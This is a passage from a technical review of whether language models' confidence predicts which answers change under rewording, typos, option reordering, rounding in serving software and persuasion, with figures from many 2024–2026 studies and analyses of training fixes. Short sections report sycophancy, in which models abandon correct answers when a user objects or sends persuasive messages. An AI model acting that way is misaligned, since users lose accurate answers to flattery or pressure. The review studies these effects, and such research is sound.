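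Testers could also use confidence to choose which questions to reword. On these figures, rewording only the least confident fifth would find about five-eighths of the unstable answers with a fifth of the tests. This may be a better use of the score than using it to replace rewording, since the paraphrases would separate the 65 unstable answers in that fifth from the 107 stable ones.

### French typos and missing accents

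*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* covers more tasks and larger models, but its edits change only spelling. They remove apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), remove accents ("ecole" for "école") or replace letters with neighbouring ones on a French keyboard. The benchmark has 4,200 triplets, each with an original question, a lightly edited version and a heavily edited one. The heavy version keeps every light edit and adds more, changing about 5% of the words when the edits remove apostrophes and about 10% when they remove accents or introduce typos. The questions come from seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and judging the satisfaction expressed in product reviews.

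The experiment used six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and 3,360 of the triplets. For each model, the researchers took the questions it answered correctly in the original version and sorted them into quarters by margin, which here means the difference in probability between the top two answers. They then counted how many became wrong after the edits. The paper gives each model's accuracy, its number of such flips and the share that fell in the lowest quarter. Together these give approximate flip rates for the heavily edited versions:

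| Model | Share of flips in the lowest quarter | Flip rate in the lowest quarter | Flip rate in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63% | 22% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 16% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 87% | 12% | 0.6% |

With light edits, the flip rate was about 7% to 16% in the lowest quarter and 0.1% to 2% in the rest.

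In every model, an answer in the lowest quarter by margin was at least five times as likely to become wrong as one in the other quarters. Most low-margin answers still stayed correct. Even for Gemma-3-4B, the least stable of the six models, 78% of the answers in the lowest quarter were correct after heavy editing. The lowest quarter therefore contains most of the answers that became wrong, but a small margin does not show which answers in that quarter will change.

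AUROC puts these results on the same scale as the X-ray study. The counts give an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.80 to 0.85 for the other five models when the only predictor is whether an answer's margin is in the lowest quarter. The exact margins would probably predict somewhat better, because they also rank answers within each quarter.

The comparison is only rough. The French analysis leaves out answers that were initially wrong, which account for about half of all changed answers. A model's wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than its right ones, so including them could raise or lower the AUROC. Heavy edits also turned only 2% to 5% of all answers from right to wrong. And unlike a typo, which leaves the structure of the question intact, a paraphrase can change every word.

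The study also measured the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, in log probability, before and after editing. Heavy edits reduced this lead by only 0.10 to 0.22 on average, partly because increases on some questions offset decreases on others. Where the answer became wrong, the average reduction was 0.9 to 1.5 in the Qwen3 models and 3.4 to 3.8 in the Gemma-3 models. These reductions are larger partly because an answer becomes wrong only if the correct answer loses its whole lead. A confidence score taken before the edit can't show which questions will have such large reductions.

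Gemma's larger drops may reflect inflated scores rather than greater confusion from the edits. Its probabilities were far too extreme, and its margins were inflated in the same way. The best calibration divided Gemma's log scores by about 1.9 to 2.4, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for Qwen3. Except in the smallest model, Gemma's flips were about as concentrated in the lowest-confidence quarter as Qwen's, which fits the argument that only the ratio of margin to shift matters.

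### A weaker result from clinical records

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* reports a text-only test of MedGemma 4B. The model read a clinician's instruction and extracts from a patient's record, then decided whether the record supported the instruction. The researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" under one prompt, and counted how often three paraphrased prompts changed the answer.

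Examples whose answers never flipped had margins close to 1, and the typical margin fell as flips became more frequent. But the relationship was weak. The Spearman rank correlation between margin and stability was 0.204, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The paper concludes that certainty alone is not a reliable proxy for stability.

A correlation of 0.2 looks far worse than an AUROC of 0.82, but the two numbers are on different scales. If a share $p$ of the items flip and no two have the same margin, then treating each item as simply stable or unstable gives

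$$\rho=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}\,\bigl(2\,\text{AUROC}-1\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The X-ray result, with 13.2% of items flipping, would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.38. In the other direction, 0.204 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.70 if a tenth of the examples flipped and 0.62 if half did. The clinical study used a graded flip rate, so this conversion is approximate.

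The sample was also small, with at most 100 examples, so a measured correlation of 0.2 could easily come from a true value anywhere between zero and 0.4. That range includes a correlation as strong as the one in the X-ray study. Using only three paraphrases adds more noise, because an unstable answer may stay the same across all three by chance.

The paper also proposed a second measure of uncertainty, the size of a conformal prediction set, where a larger set means more uncertainty. The set contains every answer whose probability passes a cut-off, which researchers choose on labelled examples so that about 90% of the sets contain the right answer. With a cut-off of 0.2, probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" would give the set {yes}, while 0.7 and 0.3 would give {yes, no}.

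The plan was to compare set sizes between stable and unstable examples and to correlate set size with the flip rate. But the paper reports a correlation only for the margin, so it provides no evidence about whether set size predicts flips. The test would have been imprecise anyway, because a yes-or-no question allows only sets of zero, one or two answers, and choosing the cut-off used half of the examples, leaving at most 50 for the comparison.

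The same paper measured flips in larger commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers couldn't test whether confidence predicted those flips because the service they used returned only the chosen labels, not their probabilities.

### Disturbances that leave the wording alone

If a small margin makes an answer fragile in general, it should also predict flips when the prompt stays the same and something else changes. *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) tested this with the software that runs a model for many users at once. This software has optional time-saving features, such as reusing earlier computations when two prompts begin alike. In exact arithmetic, seven of the features it tested would never change an answer chosen by greedy decoding. But computers round their numbers, and the rounding depends on how the software groups its calculations.

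Rane gave Qwen3 4B Instruct 3,380 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. None of the seven features changed accuracy by more than one percentage point, but each switched 1.5% to 1.8% of the answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Submitting the same problems in a different order switched about as many. The model correctly answered one word problem with 26. With one feature switched on, it wrote the same text for the first 46% of its solution, then added one word to a sentence and eventually gave the answer 13. When Rane used a slower mode in which rounding doesn't depend on the grouping, all these changes disappeared.

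Rane calculated the margin between the top two tokens at every step of the original answer and took the 10th percentile of these margins. This value predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.89. The 10% of problems with the smallest values accounted for 70% of the flips.

The figure fell to 0.78 when Rane stored the model's weights or its working memory at 8-bit precision. This disturbs the model more than rounding does, and it also flipped answers with moderate margins. That agrees with the idea that margins predict best when shifts are small. By the same reasoning, the effects of rewordings should be harder to predict than those of rounding errors.

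Rane points out a serious alternative explanation, answer length, which alone predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.88. A small change has more chances to alter a token in a long derivation, and long answers also tend to contain more near-ties, so the margin may add little to knowing the answer's length. Rane labels the analysis exploratory, and it covers one small model. Length can't explain the X-ray result, where every answer was a single yes or no.

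Changing the order of the options in a comparison is a much larger disturbance. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four models with up to 8 billion parameters decide which of two responses was better, then swapped their order and asked again. Depending on the model, 32% to 50% of 534 verdicts changed. Repeating 100 of the comparisons in the original order changed no verdicts, so there was no sign that the changes were due to chance.

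The logit margin predicted these flips poorly. Its AUROC was 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, 0.66 for Qwen3-4B, 0.58 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is barely better than guessing. Qwen3-8B's score partly reflects which response the model had chosen, since it fell to 0.59 when Shaik and colleagues compared only verdicts for the same response. If a model prefers whichever response comes first, its choice of the first response is more likely to flip than its choice of the second, whatever the margins. The models also wrote a short justification before the verdict, so a large margin may mean only that the verdict agreed with that justification.

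The models' hidden states contained at least some of the information needed for a better prediction. A simple classifier that used the hidden state just before the verdict reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85. For all four models, it beat a combination of margin, stated confidence, response length and choice.

Margins seem to be more informative in other models that judge responses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. The irrelevant cues they tested included changes to the order of the responses, false citations and claims that most people preferred one response. In most of their tests, the cues mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure of. They also found that good calibration didn't protect a model from such cues.

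Even very confident answers can change when the prompt contains misleading content. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) inserted wrong answers into prompts and found a median AUROC of only 0.62 for predicting which answers changed from the model's initial confidence. When the wrong answer had no named source, between 52% and 70% of answers with more than 99% initial confidence still changed. The result shows that high confidence doesn't protect an answer against every change to the prompt, but it is weak evidence about rewording, because a wrong answer adds false evidence to the prompt and a paraphrase doesn't.

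Tests on the largest models are harder to compare with the others. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how 11 leading models react when a user objects to their answer. They ran about 760,000 conversations, each with a matched version that left out the objection. The objection's effect on how often answers changed was several times as large on items near the model's decision boundary as on other items. But in the most affected cases, items on which the model was certain accounted for about half of the total effect.

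Both findings can be true because confident answers are so common. If 10% of a model's answers are uncertain and 18% of those flip, while only 2% of the confident ones do, each group contributes 1.8 flips per hundred total answers. Confidence would then be a good guide to which answers are most likely to flip, but a system that checked only the uncertain ones would miss half of the flips.

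## Where confidence and stability come apart

Rewording a question can change a confident answer and leave an unconfident one unchanged. If we treat the 80% of answers with the lowest entropy as "confident", the chest X-ray study gives approximate counts for all four combinations of confidence and stability. The table also includes an example of each kind from other tests.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
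|---|---|---|
| Confident | About 650 X-ray questions. Mistral-123B, asked which element has the symbol Ti, gives one answer under ten instructions, with scores of 0.79 or higher. | About 39 X-ray questions. A medical model says yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" with over 99.9% confidence, but no to "Is pleural fluid present?" |
| Unconfident | About 107 X-ray questions. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B declines to answer 97% of SimpleQA questions, and rewording rarely changes that. | About 65 X-ray questions. The same medical model, asked about pleural fluid first, says no with only 65% confidence. |

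### Confident answers that change

The two questions about fluid around the lungs are variants of one item, but they fall in different rows. The same unstable item can therefore look safe to one user and doubtful to another.

A strong preference for one answer word can also produce confident contradictions. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 questions about whether an insurance policy covers a loss. In one, a policy covers car accessories and an accident damages the driver's GPS. Each question came in nine forms. Some asked whether the policy covers the loss, some whether it does not, some whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement, and two offered a choice between A and B. The correct answer word therefore changes between forms, but the verdict, covered or not covered, should stay the same.

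Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and item had the same verdict in all nine forms. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in every form for five of the 138 items. Some of the forms are hard even for people, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered. But after removing the four forms that most often produced the minority verdict, the verdicts in the remaining five still agreed in only 33% of cases.

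A model that said "yes" to every yes-or-no form and picked A from both lists would split five to four on every item. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct split five to four on 129 of the 138 items. The counts don't prove that this habit caused the splits, but the model also said "yes" to all 138 items in the most basic form.

Here is a simple imaginary model of how such a preference affects confidence. Let $d$ be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The evidence that the policy covers the loss contributes $e$, and a general preference for the word "yes" contributes $w$. For "Is it covered?" and "Is it not covered?",

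$$d_{\text{plain}}=e+w,\qquad d_{\text{negated}}=-e+w$$

Suppose $w$ is 3. On an item with $e=1$, the model answers yes to the plain question with 98% confidence and yes to the negated one with 88% confidence, so its answers contradict each other. On an item with $e=-4$, it answers no to the plain question with 73% confidence and yes to the negated one, so its answers are consistent. The model is therefore more confident on the plain question for the item where it is inconsistent. Asking both forms would correct the ranking, because half the difference between the two values of $d$ is $e$.

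Purushothama and colleagues don't report whether items with extreme probabilities had more consistent verdicts, and they decline to treat token probability as confidence in a judgment. GPT-4's probabilities on the basic form of the prompt ranged from 0 to 1. If GPT-4 was confident on more than five items, some of its confident verdicts must have changed in another form.

### Stable answers that are wrong

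A model can be confident in a wrong answer and give the same answer however the prompt is worded, so neither confidence nor stability proves that the answer is correct.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again. They varied the wording, the instructions and the decoding settings, and sorted the errors by what happened:

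- A semantic illusion is an error that at least one of these changes corrects. The name comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
- A confabulation is an error that no change corrects, on a question where the model never expresses doubt.
- Expressed uncertainty covers questions that the model never gets right but where it says at least once that it doesn't know or isn't sure.

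Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. In one version, all the instructions asked only for an answer. The other added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how the wrong answers divide when each question has ten test variants.

| | Answer-only instructions | With "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
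| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Under answer-only instructions, more than a third of the errors stayed wrong under every condition, and the model never expressed doubt. When the instructions allowed the model to express doubt, most of these questions moved to the last row, and only 4% of the errors stayed wrong under every condition with no doubt expressed.

Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if its text doesn't express uncertainty. This is a much looser notion of confidence than token probability, because a model that gives its top answer a probability of 0.3 counts as confident if it states that answer without hedging. The large shift between the two columns suggests that many of the unhedged answers depended on the instructions, but it doesn't show what the token probabilities were.

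A confabulation can also be a different wrong answer each time, so a model that names a different wrong person under every wording still belongs in that row. PSS doesn't distinguish repeated wrong answers from changing ones either. The 36% is therefore an upper limit on the share of errors that stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

The semantic illusions may also include lucky guesses, because one correct answer is enough to put an error in that group. Gemma answered only 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly for its median semantic illusion, and Llama 13%. A model with an independent 2% chance of guessing right on each paraphrase would get at least one of 30 right about 45% of the time. Faghih and colleagues, who also treat a single correct paraphrase as a sign of knowledge, argue that lucky guesses are very unlikely because there are so many possible answers. Their argument is convincing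 for a question about an obscure date, but less so for one with a few plausible answers.

Kim and colleagues then ran seven uncertainty-based error detectors, which score each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more uncertainty. Under answer-only instructions, the average score was 0.54 for confabulations (errors that no rewording corrected) and 0.43 for semantic illusions (errors that some rewording corrected). If uncertainty tracked changes in correctness, one would expect semantic illusions to score higher. However, the gap is small compared with the differences between detectors, and an uncertain model whose wrong answers keep changing would also produce it.

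When the model could say "I don't know", the detectors missed 50% of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. Comparing answers across paraphrases would also miss a confabulation if the model gave the same wrong answer each time. Of the correction methods Kim and colleagues tested, only those that supplied outside information fixed a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%.

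### Comparing models

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its stability. In their 2024 study, Zhuo and colleagues also tested two proprietary models on the HumanEval programming problems. GPT-4o had a PSS of 0.15 and an accuracy of 79.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.14 and 76.4%. Llama3-70B was less accurate, at 70.8%, but more stable, with a PSS of 0.07, about half of theirs. Llama's lower accuracy can't explain its lower PSS, since the highest possible PSS with 12 variants is 0.45 at Llama's accuracy and 0.35 at GPT-4o's.

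Those models are old, but a similar mismatch appears in newer ones. Faghih and colleagues graded every answer to SimpleQA as correct, wrong or not attempted. The last column gives the share of questions whose grade changed with the wording.

| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 50% | 12% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 16% | 80% | 4% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 2.5% | 97% | 5% |

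GPT-4.1-Mini's grades are steadier than GPT-4.1's largely because it is wrong so often. Different wrong answers get the same grade, so its answers may vary more than the last column suggests. Qwen2.5-7B's grades are steadier still, and it almost never answers. On TruthfulQA, where both GPT models are right most of the time, GPT-4.1 is steadier, with conflicting grades on 21% of questions compared with 25% for GPT-4.1-Mini.

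None of these comparisons includes confidence. The insurance questions come closer, because Purushothama and colleagues report the range of probabilities each model gave on the basic form. Training OLMo-2-7B to follow instructions widened its range from 0.19–0.56 to 0.00–0.99, but the model gave its majority verdict on an average of 5.9 of the nine forms before training and 5.8 after. Tossing a coin for each form would give an average of 5.7. Ministral-8B-Instruct averaged 6.3, although its probabilities stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6.

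A range shows only the extremes, not average confidence. Still, the two OLMo versions are a real case similar to the earlier example of doubling a model's logits, because training made the probabilities much more extreme without making the verdicts more consistent. GPT-4 had both the full range and the highest average agreement, 7.4, so extreme probabilities don't rule out stability.

### Long answers and reasoning

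Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may leave only one sensible final answer. The final token can then have a probability close to 1, even if a different wording of the prompt would have led to different reasoning and a different answer.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $r$ for a piece of reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The model's overall probability of giving that answer is

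$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

A model's token confidence in its final answer measures only $P(a\mid x,r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $r$ that the model wrote. Suppose that on a word problem, a model follows one line of reasoning with probability 0.55 and concludes that the answer is 26, or follows another with probability 0.45 and concludes that it is 13. It writes the final number with 99.9% confidence in both cases, even though its overall probability of answering 26 is only about 55%. A rewording that swapped the two probabilities would change the answer under greedy decoding but leave the final confidence at 99.9%.

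The uncertainty in this example is at the token where the paths divide. A score based on small margins throughout the text could detect it. Rane's score detected changes caused by rounding errors this way, although answer length predicted them almost as well. Sampling the whole solution many times would also show the split, with about 11 of every 20 solutions ending in 26, but this takes much more computation than reading one probability and still tests only one wording.

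Faghih and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models with and without long written reasoning. The table gives the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade across paraphrases. The MATH-500 figures for runs with reasoning are calculated from the paper's flip rates.

| | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
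| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 20.2% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.3% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 19.2% | 9.9% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 20.5% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Reasoning made the grades more consistent on mathematics and common misconceptions, but less consistent on SimpleQA. A likely reason is that a model can work out or check a calculation but can't derive an obscure fact it never learned. With reasoning, these three models answered only 2% to 4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so most of the changes in grade must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt.

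The rows don't cover identical sets of questions. On TruthfulQA, for example, the 8B model has 382 graded questions without reasoning and 262 with it. The MATH-500 sample is also small, with at most 152 problems, so a difference of one or two points there means little.

Even with reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 95% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording but solved only 71% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their results can't show whether the model was nearly certain of the final answers that changed, as in the example with 26 and 13.

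### A stable decision in an unstable format

Sometimes the model's decision survives a rewording but the reply becomes unusable. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read, giving the category, a short quotation that supported it and three telling phrases from the article. Maiti and Chowdhury wrote one base prompt and three rewordings with the same requirements. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

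| | Base | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with readable JSON | 99% | 31% | 98% | 31% |
| Replies that follow every rule | 50% | 0.7% | 58% | 8% |
| Same category as under the base prompt | – | 94% | 95% | 95% |

In one example, the model correctly put a golf article under sports with both the base prompt and the reworded one. But with the reworded prompt, it left out the square brackets around the list of phrases, so a program couldn't read the JSON. Chance doesn't explain such failures, because for 98% of the articles, three runs of the base prompt either all gave readable JSON or all failed to.

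Confidence in the category wouldn't reveal this problem, because the model writes the category near the start of the reply and makes the mistake later, at a bracket. The probabilities at the bracket might give some warning, but Maiti and Chowdhury didn't measure any probabilities. A developer who needs a readable reply therefore has to check the format separately.

Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern. Its share of readable replies fell from 95% to 15% and 28% under two rewordings, but its category matched the one it gave under the base prompt in 83% and 92% of cases. Five other models produced readable JSON at least 84% of the time under every prompt.

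Olmo-3-7B was the exception. Its categories under reworded prompts matched those from the base prompt in only 20% to 35% of cases. But when Maiti and Chowdhury ran the base prompt three times, the model's categories were consistent for only 34% of the articles, so rewording can't be the main cause of the mismatches. The low figures may be partly due to replies in which their software found no category.

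### When the prompt adds an argument

An argument for a wrong answer, like the inserted wrong answers discussed earlier, does more than reword the prompt. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested how six models respond to such arguments. The researchers asked the models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a post was hateful, then sent them up to four persuasive messages. After each message, they asked a separate question to check whether the model's answer had changed.

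Some models changed their answers almost immediately. With the basic messages, Llama 3.2-3B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on about 96% of the general questions, compared with 16% for GPT-4o-mini. Wording also made a difference on the posts about hate, where Qwen2.5-72B's robustness score rose from 20% to 43% when the same arguments were phrased more politely.

In a second experiment, the models also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. Answers with lower initial ratings tended to change earlier, and the ratings fell from message to message before the change. Answers that never changed kept high ratings. Stated confidence was therefore informative here, even though it tends to cluster near the top of the scale.

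Yet asking for the rating usually made the models easier to persuade. Average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by 19 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the posts about hate dropped from 61% to 5% with the basic messages. Llama 3.2-3B became more robust, as did Mistral 7B on two of the three datasets. Mistral's score on the medical questions rose from 5% to 28% with the basic messages.

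Some of these changes may come from how Huang and colleagues calculate robustness. Their score falls as the model goes from right to wrong on a larger share of all questions, so a question that it got wrong at first counts as robust. If asking for a rating made the initial answers less accurate, the score could rise without the model resisting persuasion any better. Asking for a rating also gives the model an extra task, so the experiment shows the effect of asking about confidence, which may differ from the effect of being more or less confident.

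## Whether confidence causes stability

To learn whether confidence keeps an answer stable, a researcher has to change the confidence and see whether the flip rate changes with it.

### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that a high probability itself keeps an answer from changing when the prompt is reworded. If so, anything that lowers the probability should make the answer change more often.

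Alternatively, something else, such as familiarity with a fact from the training text, could produce both confidence and stability. Making the model more familiar with the fact would then increase both, but raising its confidence in some other way would leave the flip rate about the same.

Confidence and stability could also both reflect the logit margin. With two options, this margin determines both the top answer's probability and how far a rewording must shift the logits to change that answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan take this view of yes-or-no questions. They call the relation "analytic", meaning that it follows from how the model computes its answer, and describe their contribution as measuring its strength. On this view, changing the reported probability without changing the ranking of the answers should not affect stability. Making rewordings move the logits less should reduce flips,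 even if the model is no more confident.

The last two explanations are compatible, since familiarity with a fact could both produce a large margin and make the shifts smaller. The question would then be how much each contributes to the stability.

### Changing the reported probability

Temperature scaling is the easiest intervention. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before softmax:

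$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and setting it below 1 makes them more extreme. The ranking of the answers stays the same, as it does when all the logits double, so exactly the same items flip under greedy decoding.

The change in confidence can be large. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, calibrated GPT-4o in this way on multiple-choice questions and found that the best value of $T$ was 4.1. With two options, that value would reduce a confidence of 99% to about 75% without changing any greedy answer.

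A researcher could choose a different $T$ for each item, giving the fragile answers high probabilities and the stable ones low probabilities. This would reverse the correlation between confidence and stability without changing any answers, so the reported probability can't be what keeps an answer stable. A margin that is large compared with the shifts caused by rewording could still be the cause, because temperature scaling divides both by the same number.

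When a model samples its answers, lowering the temperature can make them match more often across wordings. Suppose the margin in favour of A is 1.0 under one wording and 0.4 under another. If the model samples one answer to each, the two answers match about 55% of the time at $T=1$ and 82% of the time at $T=0.25$. But repeated answers to a single wording also become more alike, so the lower temperature has mostly reduced randomness rather than sensitivity to wording.

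### Copying a hidden state from one prompt to another

Liu and Chu tried to remove displacement directly. They ran a prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from a reworded prompt, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compared the log probability of the correct answer in this altered run with its log probability in an ordinary run of the reworded prompt. These are the average gaps for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge:

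| Where they replaced the hidden state | Gap in log probability | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | – |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 71% |

The gap shrank in all 11 models and on all four multiple-choice datasets, and it always shrank more at deeper layers. Liu and Chu conclude that displacement causes prompt sensitivity.

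Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. Replacing the hidden states at every position would have made the rest of the computation identical to that of the reworded prompt, and the gap would have been exactly zero. The remaining gap suggests that the experiment replaced only the hidden state at the last position, so later layers could still draw on the original prompt at the other positions. Replacing the state at a later layer leaves fewer layers that can do this, and replacing it after the final layer leaves none. The gap should therefore tend to shrink with depth in any transformer, whatever makes the model sensitive to wording.

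Copying the hidden state from an unrelated question would probably make the output resemble the answer to that question, but Liu and Chu don't describe such a control. The copied state also includes the reworded prompt's margin, so the experiment changes confidence and displacement together. Liu and Chu measured log probabilities rather than changes in the answer, and the remaining gap of 0.73 is about a twofold difference in probability.

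A more informative version would move the hidden state only part of the way towards the reworded prompt's, then count how many answers change compared with a random movement of the same length.

### Training a model to ignore the wording

Flips fell most in the chest X-ray model. Sadanandan and Behzadan added a small set of weights to five of MedGemma-4B's 34 layers and trained these weights on 2,000 yes-or-no examples. On 861 PadChest questions, the share with at least one changed answer fell from 74% to 13%, and accuracy rose from 78.7% to 91.4%.

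Some of that fall may come from the choice of questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the set a "flip bank" but don't explain how they selected it. *PSF-Med*, a wider benchmark by the same researchers, reports that the original model changed its answer on 13.1% of PadChest paraphrases, while a version with extra weights in the same layers did so on 7.5%. With four paraphrases per question, this means the original model changed its answer on at most about 52% of questions. The 861 questions therefore seem unusually fragile, although the two studies also filtered their paraphrases differently. If the researchers chose questions because the original model flipped on them, almost any retrained model would flip on fewer.

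The training could have worked by making margins larger or by making shifts smaller. It used a two-part loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce. One part penalises wrong answers. The other penalises differences between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" under two wordings. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of "yes", and $d$ and $d'$ are the logit differences between "yes" and "no", the second part simplifies to

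$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\tfrac12\,(p-p')(d-d')$$

Suppose the rewording lowers the logit difference by 1. The loss is 0.116 if the difference falls from 1 to 0, but only 0.002 if it falls from 6 to 5, because the probabilities under both wordings are then close to 1. Training can therefore reduce this part of the loss by making the model very confident under both wordings, even if the rewording moves the logits as far as before. The fall in flips doesn't show whether the model became more confident or its logits moved less.

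*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports how far rewording moved the margin before and after a smaller training run with this loss on 500 pairs of questions.

| | Flip rate | Average shift, in logits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, before | 14.6% | 1.63 | 84.2% |
| After | 4.4% | 0.33 | 82.3% |
| 250 PadChest questions, before | 13.6% | 1.08 | 66.4% |
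| After | 7.8% | 0.35 | 69.4% |

The shifts clearly became smaller, by 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 68% on PadChest. The paper doesn't report the average margin, but we can make a rough estimate. Suppose the logit differences across items follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the shifts follow another with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{s}{\sigma}$$

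If $\sigma$ had stayed the same, the smaller shifts would have reduced the flip rates to about 3.2% on MIMIC-CXR and 4.7% on PadChest, and larger margins would have reduced them further. The actual rates were higher, at 4.4% and 7.8%, which would fit a fall in $\sigma$ from 4.1 to 3.0 on MIMIC-CXR and from 3.0 to 1.8 on PadChest. On this estimate, the model became more stable while its margins shrank.

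The estimate is uncertain because answers to only seven MIMIC-CXR questions still flipped after training, and the real margins may not follow a normal distribution. But these figures provide no evidence that larger margins produced the improvement.

Training with only the consistency part of the loss made the model answer "yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. Its answers were perfectly stable because they no longer depended on the image.

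The size of the shift doesn't determine the number of flips either. On 355 validation questions, the average shift was 0.70 logits after training the late layers and 0.26 after training the early ones, but neither version flipped on any question.

### Accuracy and stability respond to different training

Sadrieh compared several ways of training models on many wordings of the same task. Each wording produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every weight. For 57% of the trainable weights in Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two wordings indicated adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

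Sadrieh's methods discard part of each gradient. For each weight, they then choose the direction, positive or negative, with the greater total change and average only the changes in that direction. If three wordings produce changes of +3, +2 and −4 to a weight, the ordinary average is +0.33. The positive changes total 5 and the negative changes total 4, so Sadrieh's methods average only +3 and +2, which gives +2.5.

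In the two small models where training adjusted all the weights, these methods nearly halved the variance of a question's score across wordings, with little loss of accuracy. Mixing several wordings into the training data raised accuracy the most, but didn't reliably reduce this variance. A loss that penalised differences between output probabilities didn't reliably reduce the variance on new tasks either, because the consistency learned on the training tasks didn't carry over.

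This counts against the idea that general competence is the common cause of confidence and stability. If it were, the training that raised accuracy the most should also have increased stability the most. However, higher accuracy can increase variance. If a model goes from answering a question correctly under one wording in ten to five in ten, its accuracy on that question improves, but the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The comparison also doesn't show what happened to confidence, because Sadrieh's measures cover scores, output probabilities and hidden states, but not margins.

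### A feature that responds to phrasing

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan studied what changes inside MedGemma-4B when an answer flips. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Feature 3818 in layer 17 often changed sharply between two wordings of a question, and the size of its change had a correlation of 0.71 with the shift in the margin.

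Sadanandan and Behzadan then removed the change in this one feature from the reworded prompt's hidden state. Across 158 pairs of questions on which the model had flipped, this undid an average of 45% of the shift and restored the original answer in 23 cases. Because all 158 pairs were flips, the test couldn't show whether the same edit would disturb stable answers. They tested this in a second experiment by switching the feature off for every input. The flip rate on 4,407 MIMIC-CXR questions fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Switching off random features had no effect.

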